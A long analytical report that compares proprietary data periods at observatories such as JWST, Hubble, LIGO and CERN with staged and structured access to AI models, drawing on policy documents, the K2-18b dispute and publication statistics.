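# Proprietary periods and staged data release in big science as models for structured access to AI models

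## Proprietary periods and structured access: the basic ideas

A proprietary period is a fixed time during which only the team that obtained a set of scientific data may use them. When it ends, the archive opens the data to everyone. Astronomers have worked this way for decades, and many observatories now call it an exclusive access period. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also widen access in steps. They give a new model first to their own staff, then to chosen partners, then to customers or the public, and sometimes they post it online as a file that anyone can copy. Much of this is structured access, in which people use the model through an interface that the developer controls, limits and can withdraw.

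Observatories hold back measurements for a time, while AI developers delay the release of a working tool. The scientific practice has a long record of rules, publications and disputes, but structured access to AI models dates from about 2020. How far the scientific record can guide structured access depends first on how each practice works.

### The life of an observing programme

Most astronomers do not own the telescope they need, so they apply for time on a shared one. *How to access astronomical observation facilities?* (De Becker, 2026) describes the usual process. The observatory issues a call for proposals once or twice a year. A team's principal investigator, the scientist who leads the programme and holds its data rights, submits a scientific case of a few pages. A committee, typically of four to ten people, marks and ranks the proposals, sometimes with the help of outside reviewers,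 and the observatory's specialists check that the instrument can do what the team wants. Time is then allocated in order of rank until none is left. De Becker estimates that 80 to 90% of proposals are good or very good, so the cutoff falls among sound projects and some of them get no time.

The bar for winning time on the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) is very high. *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection* (Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz, 2026) reports that the Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI), which selects the programmes, approved 225 of 2,568 general proposals, or 8.8%, for the observing year that began in July 2026. Applicants requested 99,782 hours and received 8,009. More than 500 astronomers reviewed the proposals without knowing who had written them. Most of these reviewers graded the smallest requests on their own, while others met online to discuss the larger ones, and two committees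 reviewed the largest. STScI then checks each approved proposal for technical problems and for overlap with earlier observations, which a team may repeat only with a scientific justification. A rival who wants the same data therefore cannot easily get the observation repeated, and will usually have to wait for the archive to release them.

Programme 2722, from the telescope's first year, can be followed from start to finish. It targeted K2-18b, a planet about 110 light-years away with nine times the mass of the Earth, according to the Kavli Foundation's *Sensing the Air of an Utterly Alien World*. In their proposal, *Chemical Disequilibrium in a Temperate sub-Neptune*, Madhusudhan, Moses and three colleagues noted that earlier observations had shown water vapour in the planet's atmosphere but no methane or ammonia, though chemistry predicts both at such low temperatures. They proposed to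 watch the planet cross its star once with each of three instruments and to identify the gases from the starlight that filters through the atmosphere.

STScI's *General Observer Programs in Cycle 1* lists the award as 20.4 hours with twelve months of exclusive access. Other programmes on the list have no exclusive period. STScI also publishes the proposal file, including the target's coordinates and the exposure times, so the exclusive right covers only the measurements, and the idea is public. A second group had won 67.9 hours to study the same planet in the same year.

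JWST made the first observation on 20 and 21 January 2023 and another on 1 June. The raw files needed a good deal of processing before anyone could identify molecules from them. For instance, the team had to remove detector noise and correct for the planet passing over a dark spot on the star. In September 2023, well within the twelve months, *Carbon-bearing Molecules in a Possible Hycean Atmosphere* (Madhusudhan, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) reported methane at five sigma and carbon dioxide at three (sigma measures a signal's strength relative to the noise). The paper also reported possible signs of dimethyl sulfide, a gas that some researchers regard as a marker of life.

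The twelve months following the two observations ended in January and June 2024. An outside team reanalyzed both observations in *A Comprehensive Reanalysis of K2-18 b's JWST NIRISS+NIRSpec Transmission Spectrum* (2025) and did not detect the carbon dioxide. In April 2025, the original team published results from the third instrument in *New Constraints on DMS and DMDS in the Atmosphere of K2-18 b* (2025), reporting dimethyl sulfide, a related gas, or both at about three sigma. A month later, another group processed all three observations with its own software and rejected the claim in *Insufficient evidence for DMS and DMDS in the atmosphere of K2-18 b* (2025). A further group took the data from the archive and also rejected the claim in *K2-18b Does Not Meet The Standards of Evidence For Life* (2025).

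The outside group with the second programme also reprocessed one of the observations from programme 2722, in *A water-rich interior in the temperate sub-Neptune K2-18 b revealed by JWST* (2025). Its spectrum agreed with the original at all wavelengths, so for that instrument at least, the dispute was over what the spectrum meant.

*Managing Research Data in Big Science* (Gray, Carozzi and Woan, 2011) defines the proprietary period as starting when a shared instrument acquires data and ending, usually automatically, when the data are released to everyone. Instrument builders and funders negotiate its length, but they "never question the necessity for the release itself", partly because taxpayers have generally paid for the instrument. Caltech, a private university rich enough to own large telescopes or big shares in them, had no declared policy on data sharing at the time.

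### What access to an AI model can mean

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Anyone who has the weights can, with enough hardware, run the model and alter it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, which fill 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated that running the model in this form takes at least eleven specialised processors at about $25,000 each. They use the example to distinguish release from access, because a university may be free to download a model but lack the hardware to run it.

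Short of downloading the weights, a user can have several kinds of access.

| Kind of access | What the user can do | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Text in, text out | Send a prompt and read the reply | The weights, a record of use, and the power to limit or end it |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | Supply examples on which the developer's system trains an altered copy | The weights of both copies, and the power to refuse a request |
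| Access to internals | Read and change the model's intermediate calculations as it runs | The weights, and a choice of which calculations to expose |
| Download | Run, copy and alter the model on any suitable machine | No practical means of monitoring use or taking the model back |

Access to internals is the least familiar of these. To produce each word from a prompt, a language model computes a long series of intermediate values, called activations. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which forcing three artificial neurons in a small Llama model to a high value changes its output from "truth" to "lie". Nobody can run that experiment by typing prompts, and the commercial interfaces of the time did not allow it.

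The same researchers built a shared service that keeps large models loaded on its own machines. A scientist writes an experiment, sends it in and gets the results back without storing the weights. The service shows that studying a model's internals remotely is practical. But it runs models whose weights are already public, so it does not show whether a developer could offer the same access to a secret model without revealing enough for someone to rebuild it.

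### Structured access and the release gradient

The term structured access comes from Shevlane (2022), in *Structured access*. He starts from the idea that model weights are both information, which people can inspect and copy, and a tool, which they can use. Most earlier debate had asked which information to publish. Shevlane thought that question too narrow, because information about a tool with both good and bad uses cannot be neatly sorted by the use it serves. He cites DialoGPT, a chatbot whose makers at Microsoft worried about offensive replies and so published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not generate text with it unless they found a substitute for the missing code, which gave them full use of the model. People can also pass on published information, and its owner cannot take it back.

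Shevlane's alternative is to let people use the model while the developer keeps the underlying information. This requires two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what, through how the developer trains it or through procedures such as vetting users. Controls on modification and reproduction stop people from getting around the use controls, since anyone with the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. His main early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, offered from 2020 to approved users through an interface. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a shorter piece by Shevlane, adds that a technology's effects often become clear only when it is too late to reverse them, and that a developer who has kept the weights can still narrow or withdraw access at that point.

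The obvious objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the developer, who may also have a commercial interest in the model. Shevlane answers that open release lets each person use a model but gives them no say over how others use it, and that governments or independent bodies could take over decisions about access. The first point is fair, but the second relies on an arrangement that did not yet exist, and the objection stands until it does.

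Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out to describe what developers were doing. From systems announced between 2018 and 2022 she drew a scale of six levels:

- fully closed, where nobody outside the developer can use the system;
- gradual or staged release;
- hosted access, through a website or chat window on the developer's servers;
- access through a programming interface, which lets researchers do more and lets the developer track them;
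- downloadable, with the weights available but other parts, such as the training data, held back;
- fully open, with every component available.

The more open a system is, the more easily outsiders can study and audit it, and the less the developer can control its risks. Staged release is an odd entry in the list because it describes a movement between levels over time. It is also the entry most like a proprietary period. Solaiman explains that developers are meant to use the time between stages to watch for malicious use and study possible harms. She found no standard length for this interval, and thought that serious research of this kind takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

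### Four reasons for delay

Those who hold back data or models do so for four main reasons, which expire at different times.

The first reason for delay is credit for the producers. A team that has beaten ten others for telescope time would lose much of the benefit if a faster group could take the data on the night of the observation and publish first. Gray and colleagues treat the proprietary period as a reward for such effort. They report that some teams let the Herschel space telescope make part of their observations early, while it was still being tested. Those teams could then keep their twelve months, or release the data at once and get the observing time back in exchange. Credit stops being a reason for delay once the team has published or has had a fair chance to.

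The second reason for a proprietary period is to allow time to check the data's quality. Data from a new instrument need calibration and validation, and outsiders who start too soon may publish the instrument's faults as discoveries. This reason no longer applies once the checks are finished, and observatories can estimate in advance when that will be.

A developer that restricts access to a model for commercial advantage has reason to do so until competitors have one as good. Restrictions meant to prevent harm have no natural end, but the reason for them may lapse when safeguards are ready, or when others have built an equally capable model and holding back the first one no longer achieves much.

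Telescope rules exist mainly to protect credit and quality. Gray and colleagues write that big science projects "rarely if ever produce commercially sensitive data". Their members want to protect priority, the credit for being first to report a result. AI developers stage access to their models mainly for commercial and safety reasons. In *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane give both reasons why developers would grow reluctant to let others download large models. Distribution makes a model harder to sell and its misuse harder to stop. The purposes of telescope rules and staged access overlap somewhat, since a developer who tests a model between stages is also checking its quality.

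In AI, the two main motives for restricting access, earning revenue and preventing misuse, are hard to tell apart from outside. An interface that charges for each use also lets its owner monitor each use, so a company that cared only about revenue might build nearly the same product as one that cared only about misuse. The reason for restricting access also affects whether a fixed release date makes sense. Twelve months is a reasonable guess at how long a team needs to calibrate and publish, but developers have no comparable basis for estimating when a model will be safe to release.

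### Earlier comparisons of AI with big science

Several authors have already looked to large scientific facilities as a pattern for AI, mostly because of the cost of the equipment. Baldi, in *The Need for New "AI Telescopes"*, called for a public computing centre costing billions of dollars, modelled on JWST and the particle physics laboratory CERN, because no university could train the largest models alone. Permanent staff would run it together with thousands of academic laboratories. He thought it would differ from those facilities in one important way, by putting academic scientists in direct competition with industry.

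Anderljung and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposed that a planned United States research facility offer trained models as well as computing time. Researchers would get most models easily but have to apply for those with high potential for misuse. *Trillion Parameter AI Serving Infrastructure for Scientific Discovery* (2024) proposes a system even closer to telescope practice, in which scientists would apply for an allocation of use on very large models over a set period, with finer controls for those who want to retrain a model.

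Who pays for access may also influence which models scientists use. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) analyzed 104,226 papers published between 2018 and 2025 and found that computing credits from industry were associated with greater use of closed and larger models, though model size explained part of the link.

These writers borrow the idea of a shared instrument that researchers apply for time on, but they seldom discuss the rule about what happens to the results afterwards. Neither Baldi nor Anderljung and colleagues mention proprietary periods, and Baldi even leaves open whether his centre should put its models into public use. In 2011, Gray and colleagues noted that explicit proprietary periods were rare outside the physical sciences, although they saw nothing in the idea that limited it to those fields. They thought it was useful in practice because it turns a vague argument about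 whether and when to share into a negotiation over how long the period should last and what the holder owes in return.

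## Data release rules at telescopes, gravitational-wave detectors and colliders

The K2-18b team had exclusive access to its data for 12 months. That is a common length for telescopes and scientific satellites, whose exclusive periods have ranged from zero to three years. COBE, a NASA satellite that measured the afterglow of the Big Bang, had 36 months. Gray and colleagues connect this to its new technology, whose performance was hard to predict. They write that NASA missions typically had 12 months by 2011.

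STScI's *Extensions of Exclusive Access Period* lists the current default periods for the Hubble Space Telescope and JWST. *The ESO Science Archive* (Romaniello, 2022) describes the policy of the European Southern Observatory (ESO), which runs telescopes in Chile. *The Design and Operation of The Keck Observatory Archive* (Berriman, Gelino and colleagues, 2014) describes the policy for the two Keck telescopes in Hawaii. Facilities run by large collaborations have quite different rules.

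| Facility | Length of the period and start of the clock | Main exceptions | Open to everyone at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubble | 6 months from archiving (12 until late 2017) | No period for Large, Treasury and calibration programmes | A catalogue of planned and completed exposures |
| JWST | 12 months from archiving | No period for Large, Treasury and calibration programmes | Team, abstract, targets and exposure details |
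| ESO | Typically 12 months | No period for raw data from Public Surveys | Raw Public Survey data |
| Keck (2014 policy) | At least 18 months from the observation | Extensions for long programmes or bad weather | Neither the data nor their descriptions |
| Fermi, a gamma-ray space telescope | The first year of the mission, for the instrument team | No period since then | All data after the first year |
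| Roman, a NASA space telescope for wide surveys | None | None | All data |
| LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA, gravitational-wave detectors | About 18 months from the end of a block of observing | Data around a detection come out with the paper | Alerts about possible detections |
| Rubin Observatory, a survey telescope in Chile | Two years from each data release | Scientists with data rights need not wait | Alerts about objects that move or change |
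| Large Hadron Collider, at the laboratory CERN | About five years from collection before release begins | Raw data stay closed | Published results |

### Telescopes

Hubble, JWST and ESO mostly give a proprietary period to teams that had the idea for a particular observation, and usually give none for data meant from the start as a shared resource. STScI has no default period for Large programmes, for Treasury programmes, which build collections of lasting use to many astronomers, or for calibration programmes, which measure how the instruments behave. ESO gives no proprietary period for the raw data from its Public Surveys. Romaniello writes that ESO chooses these surveys partly for the long-term value of their data, and the teams must process the data and return the results to the archive.

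In JWST's first year, STScI classed programmes of up to 75 hours as medium and longer ones as large. Large programmes had no proprietary period by default, so a team with a 75-hour programme could lose that period entirely by adding one more hour of observing.

TESS, a NASA satellite that surveys large numbers of stars, has no proprietary period, according to Popular Science's *A fierce competition will decide James Webb Space Telescope's next views*. The Roman Space Telescope has none either. Spergel, Gehrels and colleagues (2015), in *Wide-Field InfraRed Survey Telescope-Astrophysics Focused Telescope Assets WFIRST-AFTA 2015 Report*, recommended making its images available as quickly as possible. Levenson, Bright and Murray (2024), in *STScI Town Hall*, told astronomers that all its data would be public immediately. Committees of astronomers defined Roman's main surveys. Individual teams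 can also propose programmes, but they get no early access to the data.

The team that built the Fermi telescope's main instrument had the data largely to itself for the first year, while it was also learning how the instrument behaved in orbit. Since August 2009, everyone has received the data at the same time. Ending exclusive access early makes sense when its main purpose is checking quality, because most of that work comes at the start.

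When a proprietary period starts can matter almost as much as how long it lasts. Keck counts from the date of the observation, while Hubble and JWST count from the date the data enter the archive. Under NASA's *Policy 2* (2010), written more than a decade before JWST began work, the year was to start once the data were available "in a form suitable for analysis". That rule would be better for teams using a new instrument, whose first processed files may be poor, because under the current rule any time a team spends cleaning up archived files counts toward its twelve months.

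Keck's policy protects its observers more than the other policies do. Its 18-month period covers the metadata describing each observation as well as the measurements. Each institution in the partnership that runs the telescopes appoints an official to decide on extensions, which observers can request if, for example, their project runs over several years or bad weather has delayed it. When Keck added five more instruments to its archive after 2012, it gave the original observers another year of exclusive access to their data, even if the 18 months had run out. Berriman and colleagues report that about 65% of the science files were public by March 2014.

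An archive that offers both raw and processed data has to stop people from using the processed data to get around restrictions on the raw data. ESO therefore gives processed data the same protection as the raw data they were made from.

Observatory staff need rules too, since they handle the data before outsiders do. NASA's 2010 policy allows STScI staff to use protected JWST data only for running and calibrating the telescope. STScI is stricter about the large programmes that its director starts with reserved telescope time. It releases their data at once, and STScI's *30 Years of Strategic Director's Discretionary Time (DDT) Programs* describes the limits on the staff who carry them out. These staff may not use the data or any new software for their own research until everyone else has them. For at least the first year, they may not lead research projects on the archived data or receive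 grants for such projects.

### Gravitational-wave detectors, colliders and the Rubin Observatory

LIGO, which looks for ripples in space-time from events such as colliding black holes, used to restrict its data to members of the LIGO Scientific Collaboration. Gray and colleagues describe the rules in 2011, before any detection. A research group could join and see all the data, but it had to contribute people, for example to work shifts in the control room. It also had to agree that the whole collaboration would review every paper and that all of its roughly 800 authors would sign. Some observatories had separate agreements to exchange data. The collaboration published data that its papers referred to, but planned to keep the rest closed until well after a first detection.

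LIGO first detected gravitational waves in 2015. It and its partners, Virgo in Italy and KAGRA in Japan, now release data in three stages. They send out alerts within minutes of a possible detection so that telescopes can search for light from the same event. They publish the data around a confirmed detection with the paper that reports it. They release the full record about 18 months after each block of observing ends. Outsiders can therefore act on a detection immediately but must wait to search the data for signals that the collaborations missed.

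Particle physicists keep most of their data private for longer, partly because the data are hard for outsiders to use. Astronomers can usually understand one another's processed images and spectra. Gray and colleagues explain that in particle physics, getting from a collision to a result takes many steps, each of which depends on software that embodies detailed knowledge of the detector. They doubted that anyone could preserve all of this knowledge for later users. The two largest experiments at the Large Hadron Collider each had about 3,000 authors in 2011, so a large community already had access to the data as members.

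CERN's open data policy, which the collider's four main experiments endorsed in 2020, divides the data into four levels by how far physicists have processed them:

- Level 1 is published results and the supporting data, which come out with the paper.
- Level 2 is simplified data for teaching and public outreach.
- Level 3 is reconstructed data, in which software has turned the detector's electrical signals into particles with measured energies and directions. The experiments begin to release these about five years after collecting them, and aim to have released them all by the time the experiment closes.
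- Level 4 is the raw signals, which stay inside the collaborations because outsiders could not put them to practical use.

The Rubin Observatory, which photographs the whole southern sky every few nights, gives some people access to its data earlier than others. Scientists and students at institutions in the United States and Chile have data rights, as do named researchers elsewhere whose institutions contribute to the project. Everyone else waits two years after each data release. Rubin's alerts about objects that move or change in the sky are open to everyone, though a separate security rule delays the images themselves. Early access is a reward for paying towards the observatory, so it does not depend on who had the idea for an observation.

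### JWST's current rule

STScI's *JWST Key Policies* sets out the terms for Cycle 6, the yearly proposal round that closed on 30 September 2026. Very Small, Small, Medium and Survey programmes have twelve months of exclusive access by default. This period runs separately for each visit the telescope makes to a target, starting when the data from that visit enter the archive.

A team can ask for an exclusive period of six months, three months or none. STScI requires little justification for a shorter period and says selection committees typically look favourably on such requests. When fewer than one proposal in ten succeeds, as in Cycle 5, applicants have some reason to ask for less time. A few did so from the start. STScI's list for the first year includes programme 1549, a 13.4-hour search for rare molecules in the disks where planets form. It had no exclusive period, although a programme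 of that size would normally have had twelve months.

Large, Treasury and calibration programmes have no proprietary period by default, and neither do two groups of programmes that prepare for other space telescopes. Their teams may request a period but must justify it, and the committee can approve the programme while refusing the request.

For every accepted programme, including the K2-18b one, STScI publishes the team's names, the abstract, the targets and the exposure details, but keeps the full scientific argument confidential. Rivals can therefore learn what the telescope will observe and how. STScI's limit on repeat observations generally applies when a request has the same target, instrument, mode, wavelength range and resolution as an earlier observation, and an exposure time within a factor of four of the earlier one.

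Because the proprietary period runs separately for each visit, a team that needs more than one observation gets less time alone with its complete data. If JWST observes a planet twice and the data enter the archive on 1 March and 1 September 2026, the first set opens on 1 March 2027 and the second on 1 September 2027. The team has both sets to itself for only six months. After that, anyone can analyse the first set while the team still has exclusive access to the second. In general, the time a team has alone with the complete data is twelve months minus the gap between its first and last visits. If the gap is a year or more, the first data are public by the time the last arrive. With Hubble's six-month period, the same two dates would leave the team no time alone with both sets.

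STScI lists this situation among the common reasons it does not accept for an extension. *Report of the Working Group on Strategic Exoplanet Initiatives* (2024), from a group that STScI set up to plan research on planets around other stars, recommended a proprietary period that covers observations made at several times. STScI's director was still considering the group's advice in June 2024, and the Cycle 6 rule still counts each visit separately.

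NASA's 2010 policy lets the director extend the proprietary period for compelling scientific reasons, but few teams get an extension. Only the principal investigator can apply, and STScI's Science Policy Division reviews the request before the director decides. STScI gives examples of past requests and their outcomes.

| Usually refused | Approved in the past |
|---|---|
| The work is part of a student's thesis, or a postdoctoral researcher is doing it | The principal investigator took parental leave |
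| Funding or hiring came late | The principal investigator had serious health problems |
| Some observations failed, or the team wants more data | The principal investigator had a serious personal emergency |
| Another team member took parental leave or fell seriously ill | A team member died |

STScI says it sets a very high bar for extending the proprietary period as a matter of fairness, presumably to other astronomers waiting for the data. This disadvantages teams in which a junior member does most of the analysis, because that person's illness or parental leave does not usually count as grounds for an extension. STScI nearly always grants requests to shorten or give up the period.

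### The dispute over ending JWST's period

Before JWST was launched, NASA tried to shorten its exclusive-use period from twelve months to six. Smith (2015), in *General Observers Exclusive Use Period Policy*, presented NASA's case to astronomers. Smith argued that giving more people access would produce more studies, since work based on archived data already outnumbered work by the original observers for Hubble and for Chandra, NASA's X-ray telescope. Earlier access would also lead to better proposals. Astronomers apply for time once a year, so under a twelve-month rule they would have to write their second round of proposals, and much of their third, without seeing most of the telescope's data. The delay mattered more because JWST was expected to have supplies for ten years at most. STScI's director and NASA's scientific advisers on the project backed the change, and NASA's partners in JWST,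 the European and Canadian space agencies (ESA and CSA), were consulting their own astronomers. However, JWST began work in 2022 with a twelve-month period.

The argument resumed that year, this time over eliminating proprietary periods entirely. In August the White House told federal agencies to make the results of research they fund freely available by the end of 2025. Press reports traced NASA's plans to this instruction, but the agency's own rule was older, and slides from NASA (2021) already included the sentence "There shall be no period of exclusive access to Mission data." The White House instruction covered papers and the data behind them, while NASA's rule also covered data straight from the spacecraft, whether or not anyone had published on them.

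NASA's *Scientific Information Policy for the Science Mission Directorate* (2022) binds new missions, defined as those that had not passed a certain stage of planning by early 2023, so it did not require JWST to change. Older missions should adopt what they can with the resources they have, and existing agreements with partners take precedence. Crawford (2023), in *SPD-41a*, told astronomers that NASA would discuss Hubble, Chandra and JWST case by case. Even new missions may hold data for up to six months for calibration and validation. Crawford described this as time for researchers to check the quality of their targeted observations, which makes it look rather like a short proprietary period.

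Still, Eric Smith, who had presented the 2015 proposal, said that existing missions should work towards a proprietary period of zero if possible (Greenfieldboyce, 2023, *James Webb Space Telescope managers weigh whether to release its data*). STScI began asking astronomers what they thought.

#### The case for immediate release

Smith's basic argument was that the public had paid for the data. NASA (2023) adds in its slides that open data increase the impact and quality of research and give more people the chance to do it. In Michigan Public's *What's the fairest way to share cosmic views*, Alessandra Aloisi, who headed STScI's science mission office, said that anyone with an idea could use the data, even if the idea had nothing to do with the original proposal. One observation could then serve several projects at once, and astronomers who lacked the resources to apply for telescope time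 could also take part.

Aloisi and Smith both cited JWST's limited life, since astronauts cannot repair it as they did Hubble. That argument is somewhat weaker now that the telescope is expected to last much longer, as the exoplanet working group noted in 2024. A year's delay matters less in a 20-year mission than in one of five or ten years, though it still slows each round of follow-up work.

Hubble offered a precedent when STScI cut the telescope's proprietary period from twelve months to six in Cycle 25, the round of observations that began in late 2017. Astronomers had objected strongly, but Aloisi said that nobody now remembered the change. She also said that STScI had seen no rise in informal complaints about scooping (Bartels, 2022, *NASA may unlock future James Webb Space Telescope data*). This is weak evidence because astronomers had no formal way to complain. Publication records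 offer a better test. We can also infer little about a move to zero from a smooth move to six months, because a prepared team can write a paper in six months, but with no proprietary period its only lead is its preparation.

#### The case for keeping a period

In late 2022, Jason Wright, an astronomer at Pennsylvania State University, set out the objections to immediate release in a Scientific American article, *NASA's Plan to Make JWST Data Immediately Available Will Hurt Astronomy*. He wrote that an astronomer may spend years on an idea and months on a proposal, and then someone else may take the data from the archive and publish first. To avoid this, he argued, teams would rush, skip checks and produce more wrong results. Economists have modelled this trade-off between speed and care.

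Wright thought the burden would fall unevenly. Early-career scientists need credit for discoveries to find permanent jobs. People with children, heavy teaching duties or other commitments cannot work through the night to stay ahead. Eilat Glikman, who teaches at Middlebury College in Vermont, made the same point to Michigan Public from her own experience. Writing her first successful Hubble proposal took about two weeks of full-time work, and teaching limits her time to work on the resulting data.

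Jackie Faherty of the American Museum of Natural History had worked on early JWST data due to be released very quickly. She supported open access in principle but disliked constantly wondering whether someone else was working on the same data, and she said early-career colleagues found this particularly hard. Her account supports Wright's claim about pressure, though she did not say the pressure had led to errors.

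Both sides appealed to fairness. Supporters of immediate release said it would help astronomers at poorer institutions. Wright replied that those astronomers would lose protection for their own data and gain only data that someone else was already working hard on, and that better-resourced groups would win most of the resulting races. This argument is persuasive where outsiders want to answer the same question as the original team, but much less so where they have a different question, which was the use Aloisi had in mind. The data become public after a year in any case, so the disagreement is over how much that year is worth to each group.

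Michael New, a senior NASA official, suggested giving disadvantaged astronomers more resources. Wright answered that they lack time, and that money can only partly make up for this. A grant might pay for an assistant or a nanny, but a proprietary period gives everyone time at little expense. Wright accepted immediate release for large surveys and for urgent observations that bypass the usual competition.

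Several people looked for ways to protect credit without closing the archive. Wright considered requiring authors to cite the proposal behind the data, or to offer its team co-authorship if the team had not yet published. He saw difficulties in making strangers co-authors, and regarded both ideas as secondary to keeping the proprietary period. Aloisi also raised co-authorship, and hoped for a culture in which astronomers leave the original question to the team that asked it. Faherty wanted teams to be able to apply for a short period of exclusive access.

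Such exceptions would need looser rules than STScI applies now. Aloisi said graduate students and researchers with heavy teaching loads might deserve extra time, and Crawford gave a student's thesis as a reason for departing from NASA's policy. STScI routinely refuses to extend the current period for a thesis. It might decide differently if the default period were zero, but the committee that selects programmes would then have to judge applicants' personal circumstances. STScI currently hides applicants' identities from that committee so that it judges only the science.

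#### What the partners and advisers did

NASA could not shorten the one-year period alone, because its agreements with ESA and CSA specify that length and its 2010 policy lets STScI's director reduce the default only if all three agencies agree. In 2022 Aloisi expected any cut to be gradual. Michael New seemed open to this and suggested that halving the period would be a start, according to Photonics Online (2023). In the same report, Mercedes López-Morales, who chaired the committee that represents JWST's users, said a cut might conflict with NASA's efforts to bring in a wider range of astronomers but would also benefit the many groups that fail to win telescope time.

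After its survey closed in February 2023, STScI appointed an advisory committee of five astronomers, including Wright and chaired by Adam Burgasser of the University of California, San Diego. STScI asked the committee to assess the survey responses and advise on reducing the default "to non-zero values", so abolition was no longer immediately at issue. It also asked when a team should get longer than the default, and how astronomers should behave towards teams whose period had become shorter. The committee's report was due by 1 July 2024.

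Later in 2024, STScI told Cycle 4 applicants in *JWST Data Rights and Duplications* that a shorter, non-zero period was under discussion but undecided. The terms for Cycle 6 no longer mention such talks. STScI's *The Report from the 20th JSTUC Meeting Is Now Available* (2026) lists the selection process, the data-processing software and plans for Cycle 6 among the topics the users committee discussed in May 2026, but does not list exclusive access. NASA still encourages older missions to adopt the new policy but does not require it, according to *SMD Science Information Policy (SPD-41a)*, a set of answers it updated in March 2026.

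In late 2026, four years after the dispute began, JWST's smaller programmes still have the twelve-month proprietary period they started with. Proprietary periods have been abolished on new missions such as Roman, where no observer already had one.

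## Publication records: how soon teams publish and how much outsiders add

Publication records are a better test of Hubble's shorter proprietary period than the lack of complaints. Observatory staff keep lists of the papers that use each telescope's data. They can use these lists to work out how long teams take to publish and how much other astronomers publish from the same data.

In *The Impact of the MAST Data Archive*, Shaw, Novacescu and colleagues (2025) identified over 37,000 refereed papers from the past 50 years that analysed data from MAST. MAST is STScI's archive of data from more than twenty space missions, including Hubble and JWST.

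### How the MAST study counted papers

Software first searches the text of nearly 40 journals for mission names. A staff member then checks how each paper used the data, partly because a name like Kepler can mean a NASA telescope, a crater on the Moon or the astronomer. A paper counts only if its authors drew a scientific conclusion from their own analysis of a mission's data, which excludes papers that merely mention a mission, describe an instrument or reprint a Hubble image.

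To test the method, two groups of staff reread 219 papers. They estimated that earlier reviewers had caught about 97% of the references to Hubble and JWST and 90% of those to other missions. The reviewers had also misjudged whether a paper counted as science about 5% of the time. Errors of that size matter little in a total of 37,000.

Deciding who is an outsider is harder. For Hubble and JWST, Shaw and colleagues compared each paper's authors with the team that had proposed the observations. They called a paper archival if the two had no names in common, and part-archival if it used data from several programmes and shared authors with only some of their teams. This method probably undercounts outside use, because a paper still counts as a team paper if one member of a large team returns to old data ten years later with new collaborators.

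### How much outsiders add

Archival papers based on Hubble data had begun to outnumber team papers by 1998, within a decade of the telescope's launch. In their abstract and conclusions, Shaw and colleagues say archival papers now lead by more than three to one. In their detailed analysis, they write that team papers number less than half of the archival and part-archival papers combined, a ratio of more than two to one. Both statements can be true, but the lower figure is safer to quote.

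JWST seems to be following the same pattern. By the end of 2024, two and a half years after it began scientific work, about a third of its papers came from outside the observing teams, although most teams had a year of exclusive access. Data from its earliest programmes, which STScI released quickly to encourage outside research, led to a median of 18 papers per programme, compared with two for ordinary programmes. Early release was probably not the only reason, since these were also the first JWST data that anyone could use.

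Other observatories have made similar counts. *Astronomical Data Management* (Norris, Andernach and colleagues) collects older figures for Hubble and for the International Ultraviolet Explorer (IUE), a satellite whose data astronomers still use three decades after it shut down. *Spitzer Publication Statistics* (Scire, Rebull and Laine, 2022) covers NASA's Spitzer infrared telescope, which operated from 2003 to 2020. *ALMA Publication Statistics* (Stoehr, Díaz Trigo and colleagues, 2026) covers ALMA, a large radio observatory in Chile with a proprietary period of twelve months.

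| Telescope and date | Archival papers | Basis of the count | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| IUE, 1995 | Five for each paper from the original data | Use of archived data | Norris and colleagues |
| Hubble, 2004 | About three for each paper from the original data | Use of data retrieved from the archive | Norris and colleagues |
| Hubble, 2004 | 34% of papers | Authors compared with the observing team | Scire and colleagues |
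| Spitzer, to 2020 | Most papers, including part-archival ones | Authors compared with the observing team | Scire and colleagues |
| ESO, 2022 | About 40% of papers, including part-archival ones | Use of the archive | Romaniello |
| ALMA, 2024 | 39% of papers, including part-archival ones | Authors compared with the observing team | Stoehr and colleagues |

The two Hubble figures from 2004 differ widely because they use different definitions, with about three quarters of the papers archival by one count and about a third by the other. *Assessing your Observatory's Impact* (2024), a guide for the staff who compile these lists, warns that differences in search criteria make true comparisons between observatories difficult. Trends at a single observatory are more reliable. At ALMA, the number of papers that use only a team's own data has been roughly flat since 2019, and all the growth has come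 from papers that use the archive.

Norris and colleagues concluded that observatories could in principle quadruple their scientific output by opening their archives. That estimate assumes that astronomers who write archival papers would otherwise have written nothing, when many would have worked on something else. It also compares opening the data with keeping them closed forever. The JWST dispute was about whether to open the data after a year, after six months or at once. When astronomers use data for decades, a six-month delay makes little difference to the total number of papers. It may matter more for planning follow-up observations.

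Making data public does not ensure that people use them. Spitzer's largest early programmes had no proprietary period, and their teams also produced finished images and catalogues for everyone. The first of these products came out in October 2004, but few papers used them until about 2010. They were on a separate website, and the observatory's emails to astronomers mentioned them only twice before 2008. Scire and colleagues think astronomers needed time to learn about the products and trust them.

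Hubble's record supports the same conclusion. Its Large and Treasury programmes both release their data immediately, but the median Treasury programme has produced 0.44 papers per orbit of observing time, compared with 0.13 for the median Large programme. Treasury programmes are meant for wide use from the start, and STScI expects their teams to supply finished products.

### Hubble's cut from twelve months to six

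If exclusive access lets teams publish more slowly, the shorter exclusive period that began with Cycle 25 in late 2017 should have made them publish sooner. Shaw and colleagues tested this by measuring the time from a programme's last observation to the first refereed paper that used its data, whoever wrote it.

The study divides Hubble's observing cycles into four groups. In the earliest, Cycles 0 to 8, half of the first papers had appeared within about 2.1 years. In Cycles 25 to 29, after the cut, half had appeared within about 1.6 years. For cycles before the cut, about 80% of programmes had a first paper within 3.8 years. The abstract gives 1.5 years for Hubble as a whole, but the body of the paper gives it as the most common delay before the cut, not the median.

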